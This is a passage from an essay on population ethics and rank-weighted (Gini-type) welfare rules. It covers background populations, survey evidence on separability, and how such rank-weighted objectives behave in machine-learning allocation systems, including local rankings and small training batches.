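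With the gentler penalty, the ratio can never exceed 3, so history can't make it as extreme as the Gini rule allows. But the number of people at the very bottom now affects the ratio, which it doesn't under the Gini rule. When a is 1/4, everyone's weight includes a fixed 0.5, and the rest depends on the share of people who are better off. Adding many people below Ann and Bob shrinks that share for both, so their weights approach 0.5 and the priority between them disappears.

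Not every egalitarian rule takes its weights from the background. Tarsney and Thomas find that the rule ranking populations by their equally distributed equivalent becomes, in the limit, a prioritarian sum with the same concave function. The background determines only the critical level, which is the background's equally distributed equivalent. The Egyptians then affect whether it is good to have a child, but not how to choose between Ann and Bob.

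### Weights that level off and weights that vanish

Other rules give each rank a fixed weight, counting from the bottom. Their behaviour in a large population depends on whether the weights level off above zero or keep shrinking towards zero.

Suppose the weights are 5, 2, 1.25 and so on, with the excess over 1 falling to a quarter of its size at each step. If only Ann and Bob exist, option B wins by 41 to 40. If ten other people are worse off than both of them, Ann and Bob rank 11th and 12th, where the weights are almost exactly 1, so A wins because its total is higher.

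Tarsney and Thomas prove that rules of this kind converge with total utilitarianism as the background population grows, provided that the weights flatten out smoothly and the options add nobody worse off than the worst-off member of the background. More people then rank below those the choice affects, so the affected people move up to ranks where the weights have levelled off, and even a rule that starts with strong priority for the worse off ends up giving them hardly any. The exception is someone worse off than the whole background, who stays near the bottom and keeps her extra weight.

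The rank-discounted rule of Asheim and Zuber, whose weights shrink by a constant factor β at each step, goes to the opposite extreme. It approaches a form of leximin as β approaches 0, and Tarsney and Thomas prove that it also does so when β stays fixed and the background population grows. Even if each weight is one part in a billion smaller than the last, 109 billion people ranked between Ann and Bob would reduce Bob's weight to less than 10⁻⁴⁷ of Ann's.

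This result requires the background to include people below, above and between all the levels at stake. If nobody ranks between Ann and Bob, for example, the ratio of their weights stays at β. But with over 100 billion dead people in the ranking, such gaps are probably rare.

The limiting rule also has a critical level, which is the highest level anyone in the background reaches. Adding someone below that level pushes better-off people into places with less weight, and once there are enough of them, this lowers the total value by more than her own life adds. Under halving weights, suppose eleven people have 100. Adding one person at 99 makes things worse, and adding any number of people at 1,000 along with her can't make up for it. Tarsney and Thomas call this the Snobbish Conclusion and say it seems crazy. They could understand the verdict if the person at 99 lowered the average or increased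 inequality, but neither explains it; adding her counts as bad because of how many slightly better lives already exist.

### How many welfare subjects are in the background?

Past humans outnumber the living by more than ten to one, and counting animals makes the background population far larger. Tarsney and Thomas assume that at least 100 billion wild mammals have been alive at any time since the extinction of the dinosaurs, 66 million years ago, and that a tenth of them died each year. That gives 6.6 × 10¹⁷ past mammals. A similar calculation for vertebrates, most of which are fish, gives 5 × 10²⁰ over 500 million years. Both figures are meant to be underestimates, since most wild animals die much sooner than a 10% annual death rate implies.

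The philosopher Shelly Kagan suggests counting a mouse as a fiftieth of a welfare subject, which would still leave a background equivalent to about 10¹⁶ subjects. Weighting mammals by both lifespan and number of cortical neurons reduces this to about 10¹³, a thousand times the present human population. Leaving out animals altogether makes the background only about fourteen times as large as the living population, so the limit results are a rougher guide.

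Whether these numbers are large enough depends on the choice. They are far larger than the population that a tax reform affects, but may not be far larger than the population that human extinction would prevent from existing. If 10 billion people at a time live for a century each until the Earth becomes uninhabitable in a billion years, there will be 10¹⁷ future people, and settling space could raise that to 10⁵² or so. Only life elsewhere could provide an unaffected population on that scale. The universe appears to be at least 100 times as large as the part we could ever reach, so if life arises independently in many places, at least 99% of it is beyond our influence. Tarsney and Thomas are much less confident in this possibility than in their figures for past animals.

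They guess that the animals' well-being averages close to zero, perhaps slightly below, because so many die young. If the background consists mostly of such lives, the rule with a = 1/4 produces a strange pattern of weights, almost 1.5 for people whose lives go worse than nearly all of the animals' and just over 0.5 for people whose lives go better. Two people with lives worth living then have nearly equal claims, even if one is poor and the other is rich. If alien civilisations dominate the background instead, their well-being could be very high or very low, so nobody knows where on the scale of well-being the priority would fall.

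To see how the background affects a real question, Tarsney and Thomas ask how much well-being the present generation should give up to make a catastrophe less likely. They assume 10 billion present people at an average of 1, 10¹⁷ future people at an average of 2 who will exist only if there is no catastrophe, a 50% chance of catastrophe and a background average of 0. For a reduction in risk of one in a billion, their exchange rates imply these sacrifices per person:

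| Size of the background | Average utilitarianism | Its limiting rule |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.000000002 | 0.02 |
| 10¹³ | 0.000004 | 0.02 |
| 10²⁰ | 0.02 | 0.02 |

An average utilitarian hardly cares how many people the future contains when there is no background population, but cares as much as a total utilitarian does with the largest background, since the critical level here is zero. Under the rank-discounted rule, by contrast, adding all those future people makes the outcome worse if the background is large enough and includes a few lives better than any they would have.

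Budolfson and Spears (2022), in *Does the Repugnant Conclusion Have Important Implications for Axiology*, reach a related conclusion using past people instead of animals or aliens. They expect future people to be better off than past people were. Suppose that 109 billion past people each had a welfare of 3, and the future will contain either 100 billion people at 10 or 200 billion at 9. Average welfare over all of history is 6.35 with the smaller future and 6.88 with the larger one, so even an average utilitarian prefers the larger future, although each person in it has lower welfare.

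Their general argument also assumes that if we keep adding people at some level, the population's equally distributed equivalent approaches that level. Budolfson and Spears note that some rank-dependent rules violate this condition because they let a tiny fraction of the population matter more than the vast majority. Examples are maximin and the rank-discounted rule, which economists designed to combine rank weights with a varying population. So population size and history push many rules towards agreement, but not these two.

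### Leaving out whatever we cannot affect

A defender of a non-separable rule could apply it only to the part of the world that our choices can still influence. This would exclude the ancient Egyptians, the dinosaurs' successors and unreachable aliens. Unlike counting only present and future people, this restriction would also exclude distant contemporaries whom no signal from us could reach in time.

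Tarsney and Thomas reply that this gives up the attractive idea that we have reason to make the world as a whole better. An act might raise the average in the part of the world we can influence while lowering it overall, and it is hard to see why the local increase should count in the act's favour. This reply has less force against Buchak, who already thinks overall good is always the good of some particular group.

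Their next reply, which is harder to avoid, is that two people who follow the restricted rule can work against each other even if they agree about everything. Suppose Alice acts first and creates either one person at 0, who will be dead when Ben acts, or one person at −1, who will still be alive. Ben then creates either three people at 5 or one person at 6. Both maximise the average over the people they can still affect.

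If Alice creates the person at 0, Ben ignores him and creates one person at 6, so the average is 3 from Alice's point of view. If she creates the person at −1, Ben does better by creating three people at 5, which makes the average 3.5 instead of 2.5. Alice therefore creates the person with the bad life. Both would have preferred that she create the person at 0 and he create three people at 5, for an average of 3.75 for Alice and 5 for Ben. Binding agreements could prevent some of these conflicts, but a rule that counts the same people at every date doesn't create them.

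The restriction may not even shrink the background enough. Most decisions will barely change how many wild animals live at each level of well-being over the next century, and Tarsney and Thomas estimate that there will be at least 10¹² mammals or 10¹⁴ vertebrates. Under these rules, only the number of individuals at each level matters, so animals can belong to the background even if our choices change which ones are born. Most living humans also belong to the background when a charity decides how to spend a million dollars.

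### Changing a decision by changing the background

If what someone should do depends partly on the background population, other people can influence her by adding to it. Tarsney and Thomas imagine that everyone in our galaxy is an average utilitarian and everyone in the Andromeda galaxy is a total utilitarian. The two galaxies can exchange messages but can't otherwise affect each other. The Andromedans want us to maximise total well-being, so they create an astronomical number of small animals with short, bland lives and well-being close to zero, and send us the evidence. Our critical level falls to about zero, and we start to act like total utilitarians.

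The Andromedans may also have made the universe worse by our own standards, since adding all those lives at zero lowers the average if it was positive before. Their only reason for creating those lives was our commitment to the average. Outsiders can't influence our choices this way if we follow an additive rule, because nothing they do to the background population changes how the rule ranks our options.

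Rank weights allow more precise interference with a planner's choices. Someone who wants a Gini planner to favour Ann over Bob could create many people whose welfare falls between theirs, and someone who wants the planner to favour Bob could create people better off than both. Neither has to offer the planner anything or threaten her, and a convincing false report that such people exist would work as well as creating them.

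Tarsney and Thomas don't consider this kind of exploitation a strong objection, because almost every agent, including a total utilitarian, can be exploited in some way. That seems right about the galaxies, since creating whole populations to influence a decision would be very difficult. False reports would be easier to produce, and a planner who relies on uncertain estimates of past well-being has few ways to check them.

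### From rank-discounting to egoism

So far we have assumed that the size of the background population is known. When it is uncertain, some non-separable rules give enormous weight to the possibility that hardly anyone else exists. The extreme case is solipsism, the hypothesis that only the person making the choice exists. Tarsney (2021), in *Average Utilitarianism Implies Solipsistic Egoism*, argues that nobody should give solipsism a probability below about one in a billion. Tarsney's reasons are that we should be at most 90% confident that our ordinary picture of reality is basically right, and that solipsism is one of a fairly small number of known alternatives.

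Suppose that Ava, an average utilitarian, gives solipsism a probability of 10⁻⁹ and otherwise believes there are 10¹⁸ welfare subjects. She can take one unit of well-being for herself or give a thousand units to each of a thousand others. If the others are real, helping them raises the average by 10⁶/10¹⁸ = 10⁻¹². If she is alone, taking the unit raises the average by 1, so the expected increase is 10⁻⁹. Being selfish is therefore a thousand times better in expectation, although Ava is almost certain that it does only a millionth as much good.

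The rank-discounted rule makes this much worse. In Tarsney's example, β is 0.99999, and Ragnar can take one unit for himself or give one unit to each of a million others, none of whom is among the billion worst off. Each of their gains has a weight below β raised to the power of a billion, so helping all of them is worth less than about 10⁻⁴³³⁷. If solipsism is true, Ragnar's own gain has nearly full weight because he is the worst-off person in the world. Even if the probability of solipsism is only one in a billion, the selfish option is better by a factor of more than 10⁴³⁰⁰.

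Ragnar could choose a β closer to 1. But if the people he can help rank above 10¹⁸ others, β has to be so close to 1 that the weights fall by only about 0.0004% over 117 billion successive places. The rule would then be almost indistinguishable from total utilitarianism in any population of human size. Tarsney also points out that, for any fixed β, learning that the world contains far more welfare subjects could bring the egoism back.

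Prioritarianism avoids the problem because a gain to a stranger adds the same amount to its sum however many people exist. The rule that subtracts an inequality penalty from total well-being also avoids it. When a is 1/4, this rule gives each small gain a weight between 0.5 and 1.5, and Ragnar's own gain a weight of 1 if he is alone, so a one-in-a-billion chance that he is alone can't make his gain outweigh the gains to a million strangers. The usual Gini rule is as vulnerable as average utilitarianism because it also divides by population size.

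Ignoring very small probabilities would deal with solipsism but not with more ordinary uncertainty. Suppose an average utilitarian is 99% sure that all vertebrates are welfare subjects and thinks there is a 1% chance that only humans are. On the figures above, a gain of one unit raises the average over 4 billion times as much if only humans count. She must therefore give the human-only hypothesis about 40 million times as much weight in her decisions as the vertebrate hypothesis. This also limits the practical use of the convergence results, which apply to uncertain choices only if the background population is certain to be large enough.

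Tarsney discusses a different way of handling risk that might help, Thomas's proposal to divide expected total welfare by the expected number of people. This stops small populations from dominating, but it can favour an option that is sure to turn out worse. Suppose the first option leads to one person at welfare 10 if a coin lands heads and nine people at 20 if it lands tails, while the second leads to nine people at 11 on heads and one person at 21 on tails. The second has the higher average however the coin lands, but Thomas's method scores the first at 19 and the second at 12.

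## What people say in experiments about unaffected people

The Egyptology objection starts from intuitions that a few philosophers have reported. Economists and health researchers have asked larger groups of people how to divide money or health, and some of their questions test whether people ignore anyone the choice doesn't affect.

### Changing only the unaffected patients

In the most direct test, Turpcu, Bleichrodt and colleagues (*How to aggregate health?*, 2012) asked 345 students to choose between two treatments that would distribute health differently among patients. Between questions, they changed only the condition of the patients whose health would be the same under either treatment. Someone who accepts separability should give the same answer each time.

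Many students didn't, but the number depended on the presentation. In the implicit version, students had to notice for themselves which outcomes the two treatments shared, whereas in the explicit version they could read this in the question.

| Experiment | Version | Violations of separability | Error rate that would produce them |
|---|---|---|---|
| First (162 students) | Implicit | 44% | 33% |
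| First | Explicit | 28% | 17% |
| Second (183 students) | Implicit | 31% | 19% |
| Second | Explicit | 8% | 4% |

The last column shows how far carelessness could explain the results. Suppose that every student accepts separability but picks the wrong treatment by mistake with probability e. Two answers that should match will then differ with probability 2e(1 − e). An error rate of 4% would produce the 8% figure and is easy to believe, so that figure is compatible with nearly everyone accepting separability. Carelessness is a less likely explanation for the 44% figure, because it would require an error rate of 33%, which is not far from guessing.

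Rank weights don't explain the difference between the versions either. Someone who weights patients by rank should switch just as often in the explicit version, because the distributions are the same. But the explicit version may not be neutral, since telling people that some patients will do equally well under both treatments could suggest that they should ignore those patients. Turpcu and colleagues doubt that there is a single correct way to present such choices.

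### Choices with real money

In *Salience and Social Choice*, Schneider and Leland (2019) asked 100 students at a Californian university to act as social planners. Each made ten choices about how to divide money among ten other students in the room, and the experimenters carried out a few randomly selected choices. The planners could not receive any of this money, so they had no selfish reason to prefer one division over another.

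One of the five conditions was separability, tested under the name "common consequence independence". The students systematically violated it in the same way that people violate expected utility theory in the Allais paradox. In that paradox, changing an outcome that two gambles share changes which gamble people prefer.

An example shows why this result is hard to interpret. Suppose that four people can have $8 each, or three of them can have $15 each and the fourth nothing. Six others get the same amount either way. If the six get $8 each, the Gini rule ranks the equal division higher, by 800 to 711. If the six get nothing, it ranks the unequal division higher, by 135 to 128. The square-root rule ranks the unequal division higher in both cases.

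Schneider and Leland attribute such switches to salience, the tendency to pay most attention to differences that stand out. If the six get $8, the options are "ten people get $8" and "three get $15, six get $8 and one gets nothing", and the one person with nothing is conspicuous. If the six get nothing, the options are "four get $8 and six get nothing" and "three get $15 and seven get nothing", and that person is easy to miss among the seven with nothing.

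Their formula weights a comparison between a and b by |a − b|/(a + b), so the comparison between $8 and nothing has a weight of 1 and the one between $8 and $15 a weight of 0.30. In the first case, the equal division wins 8 to 6.4. In the second, the formula compares four people with three, which has a weight of only 1/7, and the unequal division wins 7.5 to 1.6.

So salience and rank weights can predict the same switch. The experiment gives some reason to favour salience, because the students' choices also changed when Schneider and Leland described the same distributions differently, a change that rank weights can't explain.

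Three earlier questionnaires about hypothetical incomes also found the Allais pattern. *Empirical research on ethical preferences* (Schokkaert and Tarroux 2021), a review of the field, describes one of them, by Bosmans and Schokkaert. Students compared two firms that each planned to hire 100 graduates into three types of job with different incomes. Only 10–13% followed the axioms of expected utility theory, which include a counterpart of separability.

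The students' answers also depended on whether they judged as outside observers or imagined that they might get any of the jobs. This suggests that people don't treat the two questions as the same, which matters for Buchak's argument from the veil of ignorance.

### Transfers that leave someone behind

Other evidence comes from questionnaires about the transfer principle. The economists Yoram Amiel and Frank Cowell asked 620 students in Germany, Sweden, Britain and Israel about an imaginary country. In one question, the students had to say which of two programmes would make the community better off. Five people would have incomes of 1, 4, 7, 10 and 13 under one programme and 1, 5, 6, 10 and 13 under the other.

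The second programme moves one unit from the third-poorest person to the second-poorest. Only 47% of the students answered the numerical questions in line with the transfer principle, and 33% agreed with it when they read it in words. Almost all the students approved of a transfer from the richest person to the poorest.

Schokkaert and Tarroux read these answers as a rejection of separability. They think the students noticed that the transfer leaves the poorest person further behind, although her income doesn't change. This is plausible, but the answers don't establish it. Someone who thinks that 7 is just enough to live on and 6 is not could oppose the transfer whatever the other three people have. A test of separability has to keep the transfer the same and change the other people's incomes.

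Another difficulty is that the question is about income, while separability is about well-being. If falling further behind makes the poorest person less happy, she is affected.

These answers don't support rank weights either, as any rule whose weights fall from the bottom to the top approves of the transfer.

Aymeric and Magdalou (2024), in *Does the Gini index represent*, asked similar questions of 1,028 people chosen to represent the French population. Each question moved €1,000 from a richer to a poorer person in a group of five, and respondents said which distribution was less unequal. Among the 448 who answered all the test questions correctly, the share who thought the transfer reduced inequality depended on who took part in it:

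| Who gives | Who receives | Thought it reduced inequality |
|---|---|---|
| The richest | The poorest | 67% |
| Someone else | The poorest | 59% |
| The richest | Someone else | 52% |
| Someone else | Someone else | 39% |

Their design also contains a small test of separability. In five of the questions, €1,000 went from someone with €18,000 to someone with €2,000, and only the three incomes in between differed. In one version these were €8,000, €10,000 and €12,000, and in another they were €4,000, €6,000 and €16,000. The share of people who thought the transfer reduced inequality was between 66% and 68% in all five.

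This fits separability, but it fits rank weights equally well, because they favour the transfer whatever the other three people have. Individuals may also have switched in opposite directions without changing the total.

### How steep are the weights?

Two of these research groups have estimated rank weights. Bleichrodt, Doctor and Stolk (2005), in *A nonparametric elicitation of the equity-efficiency trade-off in cost-utility analysis*, asked Dutch participants to choose between treatments for a group of newborn babies with an unnamed disease. Each treatment would give part of the group more quality-adjusted life years (QALYs) than the rest. A year in full health counts as one QALY, and a year in poor health counts as less. Their analysis covers 65 students and 179 members of the public.

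The researchers first held the groups equal in size and found how much the better-off half would have to gain to make up for a loss of three QALYs to the worse-off half. They then repeated the question from each new, higher level until they had six steps. Each step offsets the same loss, so all six have the same value, whatever weights the two halves have. If people valued extra QALYs less at higher levels, as a concave function implies, the steps would get larger. For the typical respondent, every step was about five QALYs.

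If a gain of five for the better-off half offsets a loss of three for the worse-off half, the worse-off half has five-thirds of the weight of the better-off half. Under the Gini rule, it would have three times the weight. Bleichrodt and colleagues varied the sizes of the two groups to find the weights at other ranks. By their preferred estimate, the worst-off person in a large population has about 2.8 times the weight of the best-off, while the Gini rule sets no upper limit on this ratio as the population grows.

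The study's model allows for both a concave function and rank weights, and on average nearly all of the priority for the worse off came from the rank weights. This supports rank weights only if the model is right. Every question divided all the babies into two groups, and no one was unaffected, so the study doesn't test separability directly.

The preferred estimate also corrects for the fact that many people gave the better-off group more weight than its size would justify when that group was small. Without the correction, the fitted weights are high at both ends of the ranking, and someone with more than 82.5 lifetime QALYs has nine times the weight of someone with 70 to 75. Bleichrodt and colleagues attribute the extra weight to a general tendency to overestimate small proportions, though they accept that some of it may reflect a real preference.

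To show how a health service might use the weights, they ranked patients within the Dutch population by expected lifetime QALYs. Statins for high cholesterol cost €18,151 per QALY, and a drug for fungal nail infections €16,843. But the cholesterol patients expect 56 lifetime QALYs and the nail patients 84. After weighting, the statins cost €12,873 per weighted QALY and the nail drug €29,549.

The result depends on the choice of reference population. If the ranking included everyone who has ever lived, and none of the dead had as many as 56 QALYs, both groups of patients would be in the top 7% on the Population Reference Bureau's figures. The estimated weights in that range differ by less than 6%, so the nail drug would again be better value. People's answers about a group of babies can be used to estimate how steeply the weights fall, but not to decide who belongs in the ranking.

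Aymeric and Magdalou estimated weights for each of their 448 respondents. They compared an additive rule, based on a power of each person's income, with Donaldson and Weymark's class of rank-weighted rules. The rank-weighted rule fitted better for about 70% of respondents and the additive rule for fewer than 20%. The median δ in Donaldson and Weymark's rule was 2.23 by one estimation method and 2.04 by another, compared with 2 for the Gini rule.

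But few individuals were close to this median. By the first method, the middle half of the estimates ran from 1.3 to 6.3. When Aymeric and Magdalou let the weight at each place vary freely, only 10% of people by one method and 36% by the other had weights that never rose from one place to the next.

Participants also judged which distribution was less unequal, not which was better. A prioritarian can use the Gini index to describe inequality and still add up a concave function of each person's welfare when deciding what to do. So the result is better evidence about how people understand inequality than about which welfare rule they accept.

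### Neighbours, not Egyptians

None of these studies varied how remote the unaffected people were in time or place. The unaffected people were other patients, other inhabitants of Alfaland or students in the same room, and participants never compared more than a handful of incomes or outcomes. Schokkaert and Tarroux warn that people may reason differently about a small group in a laboratory than about a large society. In their review, they also found only two laboratory experiments that tested the basic axioms behind prioritarianism, and neither tested separability.

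Someone who switches when a fellow patient's condition changes might therefore still agree with Parfit about Egypt. A direct test could use the choice between options A and B, with Cleo at either 0 or 20. Some participants would read that Cleo is a patient in the same hospital, others that she lives in a distant country, and others that she died in Egypt 4,000 years ago. All of them would have to imagine that nobody else has ever lived, because one person barely changes a ranking of everyone in history.

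If people follow a Gini rule that ranks everyone who ever lives, they should switch equally often in all three versions. If they accept separability, they should switch no more often than when they answer the same question twice. If they switch only when Cleo is in the same hospital, they are giving up anonymity, and their view is closer to relational egalitarianism than to either of the main families of rules.

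### Are these judgements evidence about the right rule?

Some philosophers and economists think surveys have no bearing on which rule is correct. A majority can be wrong about ethics, and people who answer dozens of questions in half an hour may not think carefully about any of them. Separability also applies to every possible choice, and respondents see only a few. A student who switches treatments when the welfare of unaffected people changes hasn't considered whether she would accept that the welfare of ancient Egyptians can affect which treatment is right.

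Schokkaert and Tarroux, by contrast, defend including other people's judgements as one way to correct for bias in philosophers' own. Many philosophers test principles by looking for a reflective equilibrium, in which general principles and judgements about particular cases fit together. The judgements are usually the philosopher's own, and a highly educated man with a professor's salary may have biased intuitions about distribution. Anyone who counts Parfit's intuition about Egyptology as evidence needs a reason to disregard the intuitions of several hundred other people.

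Even on this view, how much people's answers count as evidence depends on why they give them. Bognar (2012), in *Empirical and Armchair Ethics*, questions whether surveys about health care support an argument that Otsuka and Voorhoeve base on them. In tests of separability, people may switch because they overlook that some patients do equally well under both treatments. If someone stops switching once she sees this, her first answers are poor evidence that those patients matter.

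Judgements that people keep after reflection deserve more weight. Amiel and Cowell let students change their numerical answers after reading the transfer principle in words, and only a small minority did. The students' doubts about transfers between people in the middle therefore seem fairly stable, and they count against both families of rules, at least for dividing income. The violations of separability that Turpcu and colleagues found were much less stable.

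## AI objectives that cover only part of a population

An algorithm that allocates appointments at a clinic works from a table of that clinic's patients. If its objective uses rank weights, its reference population, the set of people among whom it assigns ranks, is whoever is in the table. The Gini rule favours option B when the table contains only Ann and Bob, but option A when it also contains Cleo, at 20. Merging two clinics' patient lists or archiving a single file can therefore change who gets help, even if the objective doesn't count people from the distant past.

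### Rank weights in machine learning

An early use of rank-dependent weighting, in *Multi-objective Bandits* (Busa-Fekete, Szörényi and colleagues, 2017), applied it to battery cells rather than people. The paper studies bandit problems, in which a program repeatedly picks one of several actions and observes the result only of the one it picked. In its application, each action is a way of controlling an electric battery, and the result is the wear on each cell. The cell with the most wear gets the most weight, so a mixture of actions can beat any single one. Suppose one controller causes wear of 1 on the first of two cells and 0 on the second, and another does the reverse. With weights of 3 and 1, either controller alone has a weighted total of 3, but alternating between them causes average wear of 0.5 on each cell, for a weighted total of 2.

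Siddique, Weng and Zimmer (2020), in *Learning Fair Policies in Multiobjective (Deep) Reinforcement Learning*, applied the same formula to users. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward over time. Here each action earns a separate reward for each user, and the program maximises the rank-weighted sum of their long-run rewards. They defend this objective by appealing to efficiency, impartiality and equity, which are roughly the Pareto principle, anonymity and the transfer principle. But a rule can satisfy all three principles among any set of users, so the principles don't determine which set to rank.

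The paper also notes that the best plan at the start may not look best later. Suppose Ann gets 4 today, and tomorrow the program can either give Bob 4 or give each of them 2. Giving Bob the 4 is better over both days, by 16 to 12, but giving each of them 2 is better if only tomorrow's rewards count, by 8 to 4. In *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Siddique, Li and Cao (2026) let the program's choices depend on what each user has already received, and found that this improved fairness.

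Recommender systems involve far more people. In *Optimizing Generalized Gini Indices for Fairness in Rankings*, Do and Usunier (2022) sort a platform's users by how well its recommendations suit them and its items by how much exposure they get. They then compute a sum for each group, weighted by rank, and combine the two. Their experiments on recommending films, music and social contacts involved up to 15,000 users and items.

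They also give a practical argument for rank weights. An outcome is Lorenz-efficient if no alternative does at least as well for the worst-off person, the worst-off two, the worst-off three and so on, and better for at least one of these groups. By varying the rank weights, a developer can produce every Lorenz-efficient recommendation policy, which is generally impossible with the additive rules they compare, based on powers and logarithms. That seems to be a limit of those particular functions. For any one of these outcomes, we could construct a concave function whose slope at each person's level equals her rank weight in that outcome, and the additive rule using that function would select the same outcome, but a developer would need to know the outcome first to construct the function.

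More recent work is largely in policy learning, which uses data on past treatments to decide whom to treat next. The economists Toru Kitagawa and Aleksey Tetenov brought rank weights into this field in 2021. In *Policy Learning with α-Expected Welfare* (2026), Fan, Qi and Xu instead maximise the average outcome of a worst-off fraction of the population. Using data from an American job-training experiment, they found that policies aimed at the bottom 25% or 30% performed well by a range of standards, while those aimed at the bottom 80% or at everyone could leave the bottom quarter much worse off.

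Objectives that average over only the worst-off people in a study partly address the worry that a policy's target population may differ from the people studied. The average welfare of the worst-off quarter is also the lowest average possible in any population where no kind of person is more than four times as common as in the study. This protects a forecast of average welfare against changes in the mix of people, but it doesn't help decide whose welfare should be included in the ranking.

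The earlier *Evaluating the Impact of Regulatory Policies on Social Welfare in Difference-in-Difference Settings* (Ghanem, Kédagni and Mourifié, 2023) covered a narrower population. It measured the effects of a higher minimum wage using rank weights within that group. A worker near the bottom of the group might be in the middle of the national distribution, or the reverse.

*Online Social Welfare Function-based Resource Allocation* (Pardeshi, Foubert and Singh, 2026) considers programmes that repeatedly allocate a scarce resource, such as health workers' visits, without knowing in advance how much each person would benefit. Its learning method works for rank-weighted rules and for two families of rules that rank distributions as prioritarian sums do when weights are equal and the population is fixed. *A General Incentives-Based Framework for Fairness in Multi-agent Resource Allocation* (2025)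 also offers both kinds of objective. Developers can therefore choose between them on ethical grounds, at least in these settings.

Language models can also do the allocating. In *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard*, Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025) had 20 models assign tasks to simulated workers of differing ability. They scored each model by multiplying the return on the work by one minus the Gini index of the number of tasks each worker got. Most models favoured productive workers, which produced severe inequality. The best model scored 30.1, while a simple procedure that always chose the worker with the fewest tasks scored 36.5. This score isn't the Gini rule, because it combines the return on the work with inequality in the number of tasks.

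| Work | Who gets a rank | Reason for ranking them |
|---|---|---|
| Busa-Fekete and colleagues | Cells of one battery | Taken as given |
| Siddique and colleagues (2020) | A fixed set of users | Taken as given |
| Do and Usunier | All users and items on a platform | Taken as given, though they note that real populations change |
| Ghanem and colleagues | People in the treated group | Matches the effect they estimate |
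| Fan and colleagues | The population the sample represents | The policy maker's target population |
| Siddique and colleagues (2026) | A fixed set of objectives or users | Taken as given |
| Pardeshi and colleagues | A fixed set of patients, pupils or park zones | Assumed |
| Shi and colleagues | 12 simulated workers | Matches group sizes in behavioural experiments |

None of these reasons is an argument about whose well-being should affect Ann's priority over Bob. Such an argument wouldn't be hard to give for some systems. A battery's cells have to work together, and a clinic's patients share its staff and budget, so a relational egalitarian could defend ranking the members of each group only against one another. That defense would be harder to give for a lender's customers, who may have nothing in common except the lender.

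### Two local improvements that make things worse

Suppose two districts, each with two residents, use separate systems to choose local policies. Each system applies the Gini rule to its own residents, with weights of 3 and 1.

| Reference population | Levels before | Levels after | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| District 1 | 4, 10 | 5, 8 | 22 | **23** |
| District 2 | 20, 26 | 21, 24 | 86 | **87** |
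| Both districts | 4, 10, 20, 26 | 5, 8, 21, 24 | **164** | 162 |

Each system's score rises by 1, but the score for all four people, with weights of 7, 5, 3 and 1, falls by 2. Because the two people in district 2 are better off, the worse-off resident of district 1 has only seven-fifths of her neighbour's weight in the combined ranking, so her one-unit gain adds 7 and her neighbour's two-unit loss subtracts 10. The changes in district 2 add 3 and subtract 2.

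Terschuur (2025), in *Locally Robust Policy Learning*, writes the Gini rule's value as an average over pairs of people. Each pair contributes half of what remains after subtracting the gap between their levels from the sum, which equals the lower of the two levels. Across all ordered pairs of the four residents, including each person paired with herself, the pairs within districts contribute 22 + 86 = 108 before the changes and 110 after. The pairs that cross the district boundary, which neither local system takes into account, contribute 56 before and 52 after. Their contribution falls because the lower level always belongs to someone in district 1, and that district's total has fallen.

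Economists who measure inequality know the problem in the two-district example well. They call a measure subgroup consistent if it always improves when one group improves, the other groups don't change, and nobody moves between groups. *A Unified Approach to Measuring Poverty and Inequality*, a World Bank book, notes that the "Sen mean", which is the Gini rule applied to income, fails this test. The average of the poorest 20% also fails, so the objective that Fan and colleagues use can have the same problem, while averages based on powers of income pass. The United Nations Development Programme lists subgroup consistency as a key property of its inequality-adjusted development index.

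A prioritarian sum can't produce the result in the table. The total for both districts is the district 1 sum plus the district 2 sum, so if both rise, the total rises. This requires that the systems use the same concave function and scale, and that neither district's policy affects the other's residents. If district 1 helps its patients by hiring nurses away from district 2, the local sums leave out part of the effect.

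Critics of subgroup consistency reply that inequality within a poor district may matter more or less depending on how rich the neighbouring district is. A defender of rank weights can make the same argument and conclude that the combined score is right and the local ones are wrong, which is a reason not to give local systems local rankings.

### Learning from a small batch

Even a system meant for a whole population usually learns from a sample, and many training methods process a small random batch of people at a time. If the objective is an average of priority-weighted values, such as square roots, the expected result for a random batch equals the result for the population, whatever the batch size. The Gini rule doesn't have this property.

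The pair formula shows why. A batch of n people contains n² ordered pairs, and in n of them a person is paired with herself. Those pairs contribute the average level, μ, on average. If the batch comes from a very large population, the other pairs contribute the population's Gini value, S, on average. The expected score is therefore

(1/n) × μ + (1 − 1/n) × S = S + (μ − S)/n

Since S is below μ whenever there is inequality, the batch score is too high on average, by an amount proportional to 1/n. With a batch of one, the score is that person's level, so a system trained this way would maximise average well-being regardless of inequality.

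Suppose one policy leaves half of a large population at 4 and half at 20, while another leaves everyone at 9. Under the first policy, the average is 12 and the Gini value is 8, because three-quarters of random pairs include someone at 4.

| People per batch | Expected score, half at 4 and half at 20 | Expected score, everyone at 9 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | **12.00** | 9.00 |
| 2 | **10.00** | 9.00 |
| 3 | **9.33** | 9.00 |
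| 4 | 9.00 | 9.00 |
| 10 | 8.40 | **9.00** |
| 100 | 8.04 | **9.00** |

With batches of two or three, the system would choose the unequal policy, although the Gini rule ranks it lower for the whole population.

*Distributionally Robust Optimization with Bias and Variance Reduction* (2023) describes the same difficulty for rank-weighted training objectives in general. Using a batch instead of the full data set gives a biased estimate of the direction in which to improve the system. For the Gini rule, leaving out the pairs in which someone is matched with herself removes the bias, so a batch of two people is enough. More generally, when Donaldson and Weymark's δ is a whole number, the rule's value in a large population is the expected level of the worst off of δ people drawn at random, so any batch of at least δ people gives an unbiased estimate of it.

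The bias can also distort comparisons between places. *Mind the Income Gap* (De Nicolò, Ferrante and Pacei, 2021) found that small samples usually make inequality look lower than it is, and warned that an apparent difference between two areas may reflect only their sample sizes. A clinic with 20 patients in the data could look fairer than one with 2,000 just because its sample is smaller.

Their results also show a problem for prioritarians. The average square root is unbiased, but squaring it to get the equally distributed equivalent reintroduces a bias of order 1/n. In the unequal policy above, that equivalent is 10.47 for the whole population but would average 11.24 across batches of two. A prioritarian system should therefore average the transformed values over all its batches before converting the result back into units of well-being.

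Larger samples don't solve the two-district problem, because a district isn't a random sample of the whole population. More data from district 1 would improve the estimate of district 1's score but wouldn't provide any information about district 2. Before the changes, the average of the two local Gini values is 13.5, while the value for everyone together is 10.25.

### Rewards that vary from day to day

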